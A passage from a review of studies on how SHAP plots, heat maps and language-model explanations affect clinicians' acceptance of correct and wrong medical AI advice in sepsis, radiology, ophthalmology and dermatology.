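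The clinicians never recorded a decision before seeing the prediction, so it is unknown how often the AI changed their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by counting acceptance only where a person's first decision differed from the AI's. It also separates correct from incorrect advice. The Pavia clinicians also stated their agreement only after seeing all three explanations, so the 86% can't be attributed to SHAP.

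The study still casts doubt on the ratings. Clinicians rated SHAP the most helpful explanation for making a proper decision, but they agreed with most of the wrong predictions it accompanied. The two who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP plots and more than 30 on the decision trees. They may have read the simpler SHAP plots faster because they understood them, or moved on because the plots seemed obvious. The researchers judged that both generally took enough time over the wrong predictions, yet each agreed with nine of the ten predictions overall.

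The ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. Two clinicians with similar experience, one from each specialty, rated the explanations for each patient. The researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. No pair reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, on any of the three explanations. There were only five pairs, and kappa can be low even for people who mostly agree if nearly all their ratings fall in a narrow range. But if two doctors can disagree about whether the same plot for the same patient is understandable, the average rating is a poor guide to how the next doctor will find it.

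The researchers also checked whether the explanations matched the black-box model. The decision tree agreed with the model's prediction for 48 of the 50 patients, and SHAP agreed for all 50, which its design guarantees.

### SHAP plots with a clinical explanation

If clinicians find a SHAP plot hard to use, a developer can add an explanation in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about six patient vignettes before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Every clinician rated all three versions, in varying order.

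The researchers measured acceptance by "weight of advice", which is calculated in the same way as influence in the simulated ward. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the AI advises four and the doctor changes the order to three, the weight is 0.5. The clinicians also filled in questionnaires on trust, satisfaction and usability.

| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
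|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Explanation satisfaction (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the separate averages for faculty, fellows and residents. Weight of advice changed most among faculty, the most senior group, rising from 0.34 when they saw only the result to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation.

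Ratings and decisions moved together here, unlike in the sepsis experiments, and clinicians with higher trust, satisfaction and usability scores also tended to accept more of the advice. But the pattern did not hold in every specialty. Among clinicians in surgical departments, satisfaction rose from 18.0 to 25.7 and then 31.0, while the weight of advice went from 0.48 to 0.50 and then 0.58, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

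Even where acceptance increased, the increase is weak evidence of understanding. A doctor who moves halfway towards a bad recommendation scores 0.5, the same as one who moves halfway towards a good one. A doctor can also understand the explanation and still score zero, as with the rank changes in Brown and colleagues' survey. Acceptance would be evidence of understanding only if it rose for correct advice and not for wrong advice.

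The clinical explanation may also have worked because it gave doctors a medical argument for the recommendation. Reading that a patient with severe anaemia is likely to need blood, for example, could persuade a surgeon who had not looked at the SHAP plot. Even if that argument is medically sound, it is faithful to the model only if the model relied on the anaemia. The clinical explanation always came with the SHAP plot, so the experiment can't separate its persuasive effect from any improvement in doctors' understanding of the plot.

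Scoring responses to correct and wrong advice separately matters because a combined acceptance score counts following either one as a success. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant that cites sources for its answers. Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. When they believed the citations supported CORA's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice.

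In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in everyday language raised adherence to correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The researchers detected no difference between this effect and the effect on adherence to wrong advice, and they caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

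## Heat maps in reading chest X-rays and brain scans

Clinicians' readings of scans are easier to score than their prescribing for sepsis. Nobody knows the right dose for sepsis, so studies can show that AI advice changed a dose, but rarely whether the change was an improvement. With scans, pathologists can establish what kind of tumour a patient had, and a panel of radiologists can usually agree on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Researchers can therefore count how often clinicians accept AI output when it is right and when it is wrong, with and without a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues conclude from their review of imaging studies that heat maps and similar displays often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system, but that their effect on decisions is less clear.

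### Good and bad explanations of chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge AI advice on chest X-rays. All had some training in reading X-rays, but none was a fully qualified radiologist. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but might still welcome its help.

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The order of the conditions varied. For each X-ray the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The same network gave all the advice, 70% of which was correct, but participants believed they were using four different AI systems.

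The heat maps came from Grad-CAM. The network's final feature maps had 7 by 7 cells, so each cell would span 6 cm on an X-ray 42 cm wide. The written explanations came from a language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. It wrote each explanation to fit a finding the network had already chosen. The text could therefore sound like a radiologist's reasons for diagnosing pneumonia whether or not the network had used those reasons.

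Three experienced radiologists judged the AI's advice and its explanations separately. They decided by majority vote whether the advice was correct. Each radiologist also scored the heat map, the text and the combination of the two from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their scores. Radiologists who thought the AI was right scored how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding, while those who thought the AI was wrong scored how correctly the explanation pointed out signs that would be relevant to its suggestion. Wrong advice could therefore come with a high-scoring explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated the explanations highly.

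Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations with the advice.

| Advice | Explanation | Researchers' name | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Better half | Convincing | Participants were most likely to call a finding "definitely present" |
| Right | Worse half | Confusing | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map and 5.7 higher than with both |
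| Wrong | Better half | Misleading | Participants with text were 10.1 points more likely to accept the advice than those with no explanation |
| Wrong | Worse half | Revealing | Participants who rejected the advice found heat maps more useful the worse the maps were |

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, because gains in some combinations of advice and explanation quality cancelled losses in others. When the explanation matched the advice in quality (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases), participants were most accurate with a heat map and text together. They scored 6.3 points higher than with advice alone, 4.5 higher than with a heat map alone and 7.1 higher than with text alone. The paper elsewhere gives the gain over advice alone as 4.3 points and does not explain the discrepancy.

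When the two diverged, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a heat map than with advice alone, and 3.9 points lower with a heat map and text, although the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Participants seem to have used the heat map to check the AI, doubting its advice when the red patch was in a place that made no sense. This helped when the advice was wrong, but it also made them doubt correct advice.

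Whether this habit helps overall depends on how often bad maps accompany bad advice. The radiologists gave much lower scores to explanations of wrong advice. But Kayser and colleagues selected the X-rays so that high and low scores were about equally common, and a hospital's mix could be quite different. So the experiment shows when a heat map helps or harms, but not what the net effect would be in a hospital.

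Participants who read text were less sensitive to its quality. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map and 7.3 points lower than with text and a heat map together. Some of the study's smaller effects disappear after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and a heat map in the matched cases remains.

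The participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to choosing a display. On average, they ranked text first, even though they were worst at catching wrong advice with it. The combination came second, no explanation third and heat maps last. Participants also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same network.

Ratings of individual explanations were somewhat better. Participants found an explanation more useful when their own decision about that X-ray was right than when it was wrong, and the difference was about the same for every type of display. The right answers were also open to dispute, because the three radiologists agreed only moderately on whether a finding was present (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50), even after the researchers had removed the X-rays they disagreed about most.

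Heat maps were also unpopular in a newer survey of 33 people, about five of them medical students. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked them to rate eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation. Heat maps averaged 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. A box drawn around the suspicious area also shows a location, but it looks like something a colleague might draw, and it scored 3.67. A box with a written report scored 4.18.

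For each display, participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe write that 50% of participants trusted the false diagnoses, but 33 people can't be split in half, so the figure is more likely to be a share of the answers. Even with the most popular display, the box and report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but participants saw only one incorrect AI diagnosis per display, so a single difficult X-ray could explain this result. Participants also didn't diagnose the same X-rays without AI, so they might have made some of the errors without it.

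### Grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. For each of 25 patients, the neurosurgeons had to choose between glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, and a lower grade. They answered once before seeing any AI output, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a heat map. Twenty-nine of the 35 completed the survey.

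The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with both the answer and a heat map. The improvement from seeing the AI's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further improvement from adding the heat map was not (p = 0.35). That further 0.8 points amounts to a fifth of a scan per neurosurgeon. The AI alone got 88% right, so neurosurgeons who saw its answer and a heat map were about as accurate as they would have been by copying its answers.

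Jin and colleagues also reported how many decisions changed at each step. Their counts can be regrouped to show how decisions changed when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Neurosurgeon's errors | Alone | After AI's answer | After heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

When the AI was right, its answer prevented more than a third of the neurosurgeons' errors. When it was wrong, their errors rose from 39 to 47 because they changed eight correct decisions to incorrect ones. An explanation that exposed the AI's mistakes should have reversed this increase, but after the neurosurgeons saw the heat map, errors fell only to 46. They corrected three of the errors they shared with the AI and made two new ones.

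The bottom row is based on only the three scans the AI got wrong. Jin and colleagues also question the official label of one scan they show as an AI error. If that label is wrong, some of the neurosurgeons who appeared to follow a bad answer were correct. The heat map may also have had less effect because people saw it only after committing to an answer twice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this heat map had little effect on decisions already made than that it would be useless if shown at the start.

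Jin and colleagues blame the content of the maps, which gave no explicit reasons and did not describe any clinical features. The grade depends on what the tumour looks like, but a coloured patch over the tumour is compatible with either grade. A neurosurgeon who reads the patch correctly learns that the AI used the tumour region, which is reassuring but doesn't help them choose between the grades.

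Before each heat map, the researchers asked the neurosurgeon whether they wanted to see one. About two thirds of participants said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, while three wanted a map every time. Participants were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. Their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they had used it with heat maps on all the scans. The accuracy figures apparently did more to increase their trust than the heat maps.

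The participants also rated how closely each map matched their own clinical judgment, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1, but ratings of the same map varied widely. Of the four maps shown in the paper, the two for correct answers averaged 7.3 and 3.1, and the two for incorrect answers averaged 4.1 and 6.7. The researchers picked these four to illustrate high and low ratings, so they don't indicate how common each case is. They show that a map can match clinicians' judgment poorly when the AI is right and fairly well when its answer is counted as wrong.

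### More information about breast images

A heat map added little in the glioma study, and in a study of breast ultrasound images, clinicians' accuracy fell as the display became more detailed. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ten images as healthy, benign or malignant without AI, and then ten more with each of four versions of an AI system. The first version gave only a label. The second added a probability for each of the three labels, the third marked where the tumour was, and the fourth divided the marked area into parts with high and low confidence.

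The figures below are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| AI output | Accuracy | Understandability (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 73.6% | 3.18 |
| With probabilities | 74.1% | 2.89 |
| With tumour location | 66.3% | 3.07 |
| With confidence within the location | 66.8% | 2.72 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with the third and fourth versions than with the first, but rated understandability was significantly lower only with the fourth. With the third version, accuracy was about seven points lower than with the first, while clinicians' trust was, if anything, slightly higher. The understandability rating could hardly have detected a problem with the explanation, because clinicians were rating whether the AI's classification was "intuitively understandable". A doctor can understand the words "benign tumour" and still misjudge what the coloured outline adds.

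But the explanations may not have caused the drop. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness would have affected the last two most. A slightly harder set of images could also account for a difference of less than one image in ten. Unlike a Grad-CAM heat map, which shows which areas influenced the label, the marked area showed where a separate part of the system, trained to trace tumours, located the tumour. Clinicians were still significantly more accurate with every version than without AI, though less accurate than the AI itself, which Rezaeian and colleagues report was 81% accurate.

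*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a larger mammography study, looked directly at over-reliance. Its two experiments included 92 radiologists and 15 examinations. One varied how much explanation radiologists could consult, and the other tried to change their attitude to AI beforehand. Radiologists made the correct diagnosis 78% of the time after correct suggestions and an incorrect diagnosis 72% of the time after incorrect ones. Neither figure differed significantly between the experimental groups.

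The radiologists consulted the heat maps frequently, often before looking at the AI's suggestion, but made little use of the numerical explanations. So a lack of interest in the heat maps can't explain why they still followed wrong suggestions. The 72% includes mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway, so it overstates the AI's influence. But if heat maps had helped radiologists detect errors, the group with heat maps should have done better than the others. Only some of the 92 radiologists were in the experiment with explanations, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

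A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press article, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 60 of the AI's 200 recommendations (30%) by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion. The two least experienced readers made biased decisions on 41.7% of the altered cases with AI but no heat maps, and on 20.0% with heat maps. These percentages correspond to 50 and 24 of 120 decisions.

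That is a large drop, but heat maps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had had more chances to become suspicious of the AI. The altered recommendations may also have been easier to spot if the heat maps still reflected the AI's original output and so contradicted them. When an AI makes its own mistake, the wrong label and the heat map come from the same calculation, so the map may fit the mistake. Even in this favourable test, about one in five altered cases still misled readers who had heat maps, AuntMinnieEurope reports.

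Heat maps may be more useful with a statement of how certain the AI is. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast lesions, a heat map alone did not improve accuracy, and radiologists considered it the least useful form of help. A heat map with the AI's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The certainty level also most influenced radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis, so it may account for most of the improvement. The study was very small, as the correlations and p-values it reports fit a group of only four readers.

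Its radiologists found the heat maps unintuitive because the colour lay mostly along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they concentrated on features of the lesion. The map may have correctly shown that the network relied on the border, or it may have been wrong. The radiologists had no way to tell which, and the researchers could not tell from their accuracy scores either.

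### The answer key for a heat map

All these experiments score decisions against the patient's diagnosis. To test whether clinicians understand the AI, researchers need to score their answers against the information the AI used. Usually the heat map is the only evidence of what that information was, and it may be inaccurate.

Suppose an AI labels an X-ray as pneumothorax, and the heat map has a red patch over the top of the left lung. A researcher asks radiologists which region influenced the AI most, and scores "the top of the left lung" as correct because it matches the map. But suppose the network actually responded to a chest drain lower down, which the map doesn't highlight. The test then gives a perfect score for a false belief about the AI, and zero to a radiologist who distrusts the map and correctly suspects the drain. Better training in reading heat maps would only make more people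 answer "the top of the left lung".

The scores in *Fool Me Once?* don't solve this problem. Kayser and colleagues say that they measure whether an explanation is clinically correct, not whether it is faithful to the network's calculation. If a network relied on the drain and the map showed the drain, radiologists would presumably give the map a low score. The experiment's "revealing" explanations may therefore have accurately shown a bad calculation, or they may have been inaccurate and just happened to look bad.

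Benchmarks that compare heat maps with radiologists have the same limitation. In a 2022 paper, Saporta and colleagues tested seven common heat-map methods on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, a news report on the work, every method was worse than human radiologists at locating disease, whichever diagnostic network it explained. Grad-CAM was the most accurate of the common methods, which Kayser and colleagues cite as a reason for choosing it. Saporta and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid behind the maps contributed to the poor results.

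A heat map can fail such a benchmark either because it misrepresents a network that used the right part of the image, or because it correctly shows that the network used a different part. The reason hardly matters to a doctor who wants the map to locate the disease, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know whether to trust the AI, because in the second case the map is accurate.

The randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018 check only whether a heat map changes when random numbers replace the network's weights, so they don't require a radiologist's opinion. Grad-CAM passed, unlike some other popular methods. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and it may still highlight the wrong region.

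Later work gives no clear sign that newer methods have solved the problem. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods by how truthfully they reflected the decisions of their glioma network. They chose the best, SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that averages the heat maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. The most faithful of the 16 may still not be faithful enough, but the study at least selected its map for the right quality. The map still didn't help the neurosurgeons, which suggests that faithfulness alone isn't sufficient and that a map must also contain something relevant to the decision.

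Researchers could get a reliable answer key by training a network to rely on a feature they choose. For example, they could add a small mark to the corner of every pneumonia X-ray in the training set, then confirm that the network stops detecting pneumonia when they remove the mark. They could then ask clinicians to work out from the heat maps what the network used. If most clinicians failed, the researchers could check whether the maps showed the mark, to find out whether the maps were misleading or the clinicians had misread them.

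### Ratings of whether the highlighted region looks right

Many studies instead ask clinicians whether a heat map highlights the right place. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, did this with cross-sectional scans of the retina. Their AI classifies each scan as normal or as one of five diseases, and it correctly classified 91.8% of the scans from a clinic whose images it had not trained on.

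The researchers began with a dozen versions of heat-map software. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist each scored 100 maps per version, giving low scores to maps that were diffuse or highlighted areas outside the retina. The researchers kept three methods for the main test. This screening could also have removed accurate maps, because if the AI had relied on something in the background of the scan, a map that correctly highlighted the background would have received a low score.

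In the main test, 21 eye doctors (seven retina specialists, seven other ophthalmologists and seven residents) saw ten scans, each with three heat maps. They rated from 0 to 4 how well the highlighted regions fitted the AI's diagnosis.

| Method | Average rating | Ratings of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 2.49 | 61.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.67 | 24.3% |
| CGFM | 1.41 | 20.5% |

TRAST, the researchers' own method, was rated significantly better than the other two. The participants didn't know that one of the methods was new, and the order of the maps varied, so loyalty to the researchers is unlikely to explain the result. The three groups of doctors did not differ detectably in their ratings.

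Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, produced sharper patches but scattered some of them over irrelevant areas. TRAST's patches were broader and stayed closer to the anatomy. Maliagkani and colleagues warn that smooth, coherent maps may convince clinicians even when their relation to the AI's reasoning is uncertain. They say that their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and that they ran no tests that altered the image or the network.

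This warning matters because of how TRAST works. It divides the scan into small regions, compares the network's description of each region with its description of the whole scan, and highlights the regions that differ most. Unlike Grad-CAM++, which traces the score for a particular disease back through the network, TRAST does not use the disease score, as the researchers describe it. The same scan would therefore get the same map whether the AI called it a macular hole or normal.

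Such a map will often cover the diseased area, because a lesion differs from the tissue around it. An ophthalmologist will see that this fits the diagnosis and rate the map highly. But the map shows the parts of the scan that stand out to the network, not the parts that determined its answer. If the AI labelled one disease as another, the map could still cover the lesion and make the wrong label look well founded. The researchers recommend rating maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions when an AI makes more mistakes than theirs. Even theirs mislabelled about one scan in twelve from the new clinic, and a doctor would most need the heat map to look wrong on those scans.

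## Heat maps and written explanations in skin diagnosis

A heat map that covers the lesion can make a wrong label look well founded, and so can a written explanation from a language model. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps, written explanations and two other displays in large experiments on skin disease. Lay people gained most from the text when the AI was right and lost most with it when the AI was wrong. Physicians gained least from the text, and the researchers conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. But the physicians started with so few right answers that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

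The figures here come from the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives matching results for lay people who saw text, with a gain of about 13 percentage points when the AI was right and a loss of about 21 when it was wrong.

### One prediction, four displays

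In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students named up to three possible diseases for each photograph. Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI correctly diagnosed ten of the 12 for every lay participant, and an average of about 9.5 for the physicians and students.

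Each participant saw one of four randomly assigned displays. The simplest showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the others explained the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs or a short text. Some participants judged each photograph first without the AI's output and then with it. The rest saw the output from the start and reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared.

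The diagnoses and heat maps came from separate networks, but the text came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the network's label, whether or not it was correct, and asked for the reasons behind the label. GPT-4V had no access to the network's calculation, so its text, like the written explanations of chest X-rays, could be plausible without being faithful to that calculation.

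The instructions also required GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have produced a confident tone. Explanations for lay participants had to follow the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that begins with asymmetry and irregular borders. These participants had just learned the rule in a tutorial, which may have made the text especially convincing.

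### Lay people judging moles

Lay participants who first judged the photographs without the AI were right 69.7% of the time, and their accuracy rose to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
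| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This suggests that the text made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it.

Text came out ahead overall because the AI was right about ten photographs in 12:

$$\frac{10}{12} \times 13.4 - \frac{2}{12} \times 21.1 \approx 7.7$$

If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would stop helping once the AI was right less than 61% of the time, and the bare prediction once it was right less than 63% of the time. On these figures, text gives better average accuracy than a bare prediction whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

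However, average accuracy gives equal weight to missed cancers and false alarms. Almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on ordinary moles rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55).

The differences between displays are also less certain than they look in the table. The gap between the "AI right" and "AI wrong" columns is 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the bare prediction, a significant difference (p = 0.032). But in the same analysis, neither the extra gain from right advice (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss from wrong advice (p = 0.11) is significant on its own. The paper separately reports an extra loss of 4.8 points (p = 0.035), but that number matches the extra gain in the table (13.4 − 8.6), so it is probably mislabelled.

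Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, low-rated text raised accuracy by roughly ten points more than low-rated heat maps or similar photographs did. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports a narrower claim, because these results compare low-rated text with other low-rated explanations, not with better text. When the AI was wrong, high-rated text lowered accuracy by 12 points more than high-rated heat maps did (p = 0.033), much as good text misled readers of chest X-rays.

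### Physicians naming skin diseases

The physicians had a much harder task. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the right disease was among their three choices 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The table shows the changes for each display, also in percentage points.

| Display | First choice right | Any of three right | Confidence |
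|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 |

Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and with text, but neither made their first choices more accurate than the bare prediction did. The rise in confidence with text was not significantly larger than the rise with the bare prediction (p = 0.32), and the 8-point lower accuracy of first choices with text could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). These results therefore do not establish that explanations made physicians more confident without making them more accurate. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but this is true only of first choices. When any of the three choices counted, physicians did best with heat maps.

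The experiment still gives no sign that physicians need an explanation to benefit from AI. Many want one anyway. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of participants agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Specialists may also benefit more from explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found in their eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI without them. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to each diagnosis, however common it is.

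Written explanations did give the physicians a better sense of when their own diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful, but it doesn't show that they understood the AI.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, but each physician saw only about 2.5 photographs that the AI got wrong. If these were as hard as the rest, ten physicians would have had about three right answers in total to lose. Copying every wrong label would then have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 points.

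Accuracy also misses the most likely kind of over-reliance in such a hard task, which is replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. If the correct answer is pityriasis rosea, a physician who first writes "psoriasis" and then switches to the AI's "Lyme disease" has followed wrong advice but scores zero both times. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong label.

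The physicians also often did not follow correct advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choice was right only about a third of the time, even after they saw its output. Many seem to have put the AI's suggestion second or third. So their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

The medical students did the same task and seemed to rely on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. After adjustment for other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

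But this measure doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. The chance of getting every AI-wrong photograph wrong is 0.885² = 78% with two such photographs and 0.885³ = 69% with three. Most physicians who ignored the AI would count as deferential, provided they got something else right. For a lay person who is right 69.7% of the time, the chance with two photographs is only 9%. Physicians may have scored better than students just because they knew more of the answers.

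The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any AI output. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This may be true, but people who know less will more often misdiagnose the photographs that the AI got wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential significantly less often than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years were not. This pattern is less regular than Columbia DBMI suggests when it writes that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

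A fairer test needs doctors who often know the answer already. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the 46 dermatology physicians who used CORA, the assistant that cites its sources, were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% with its help. But when CORA was wrong, they gave up 17 of their 48 right answers (35%). Lay people given written explanations lost 21.1 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Their starting accuracy was about 70%, so they lost roughly 30% of their right answers, assuming the photographs the AI got wrong were no harder than the others. The tasks are too different to rank the two groups, but expertise clearly did not fully protect the dermatology physicians from being misled.

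Physicians kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it.

### Did the text create an illusion of understanding?

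Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent text "can create an illusion of understanding" in non-experts. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, but the researchers never asked participants to explain how the AI worked. Participants gave diagnoses and rated their confidence, their trust in the AI and the quality of the explanations. One statement they rated, "The explanations help me understand how the AI system works", measures felt understanding. The researchers asked no questions with right answers about the explanations or the AI, so they could not compare felt understanding with measured comprehension.

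The confidence ratings only partly support the idea. Lay people's confidence in their diagnoses rose by 1.9 points both with text and with the prediction alone. If the text had given them a strong false sense of understanding, their confidence would probably have risen more with text. But when the AI was wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy less well with text than with the other displays. Columbia DBMI goes further, describing users who leave with "an unearned sense of expertise", but the experiment did not measure this.

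People can also follow advice without thinking they understand it. A lay person who can't tell a melanoma from a mole may decide that the AI probably knows better, and a list of reasons may strengthen that impression. Wrong advice would then cause the same losses, even though the person doesn't think they understand how the AI works.

A prediction task could separate these possibilities. After reading that a mole has an irregular border, participants could predict whether the AI would change its label if the border were smooth. The researchers could then smooth the border in the photograph and run the network on it. GPT-4V cited the border without information about what the network had used, so the label might stay the same even when participants confidently predicted a change. Those participants would be wrong about the AI despite having understood the text perfectly.

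### AI advice before or after one's own judgement

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their own evidence for this is weak. By the second round, accuracy was almost the same whether participants made their diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's, with a difference of 0.5 points for lay people (p = 0.65) and 2.0 for physicians (p = 0.57).

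The recommendation is based on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's advice came first. Among physicians shown text, it was 19.0 points higher, the largest increase for any display, and Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer". But none of these differences was significant after adjustment, which reduced the one for physicians shown text to 12.1 points (p = 0.15). The measure also counts many people as deferential simply because they didn't know the answer.

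Other studies don't show a clear advantage for either order. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which diagnosis was better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians' accuracy also rose substantially whether the AI contributed during their reasoning or after it.

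Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent over-reliance either. Physicians in the CORA study did this and still gave up 17 correct answers. Time pressure could make over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI. Their estimates shifted moderately towards the AI's figure, and more strongly when they had to hurry. A clinician with two minutes per patient may write down a hasty first diagnosis that is easy to abandon.

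Recording the first judgement is still useful because it lets a hospital see which answers the AI changed and whether those changes were improvements.

### Newer language models

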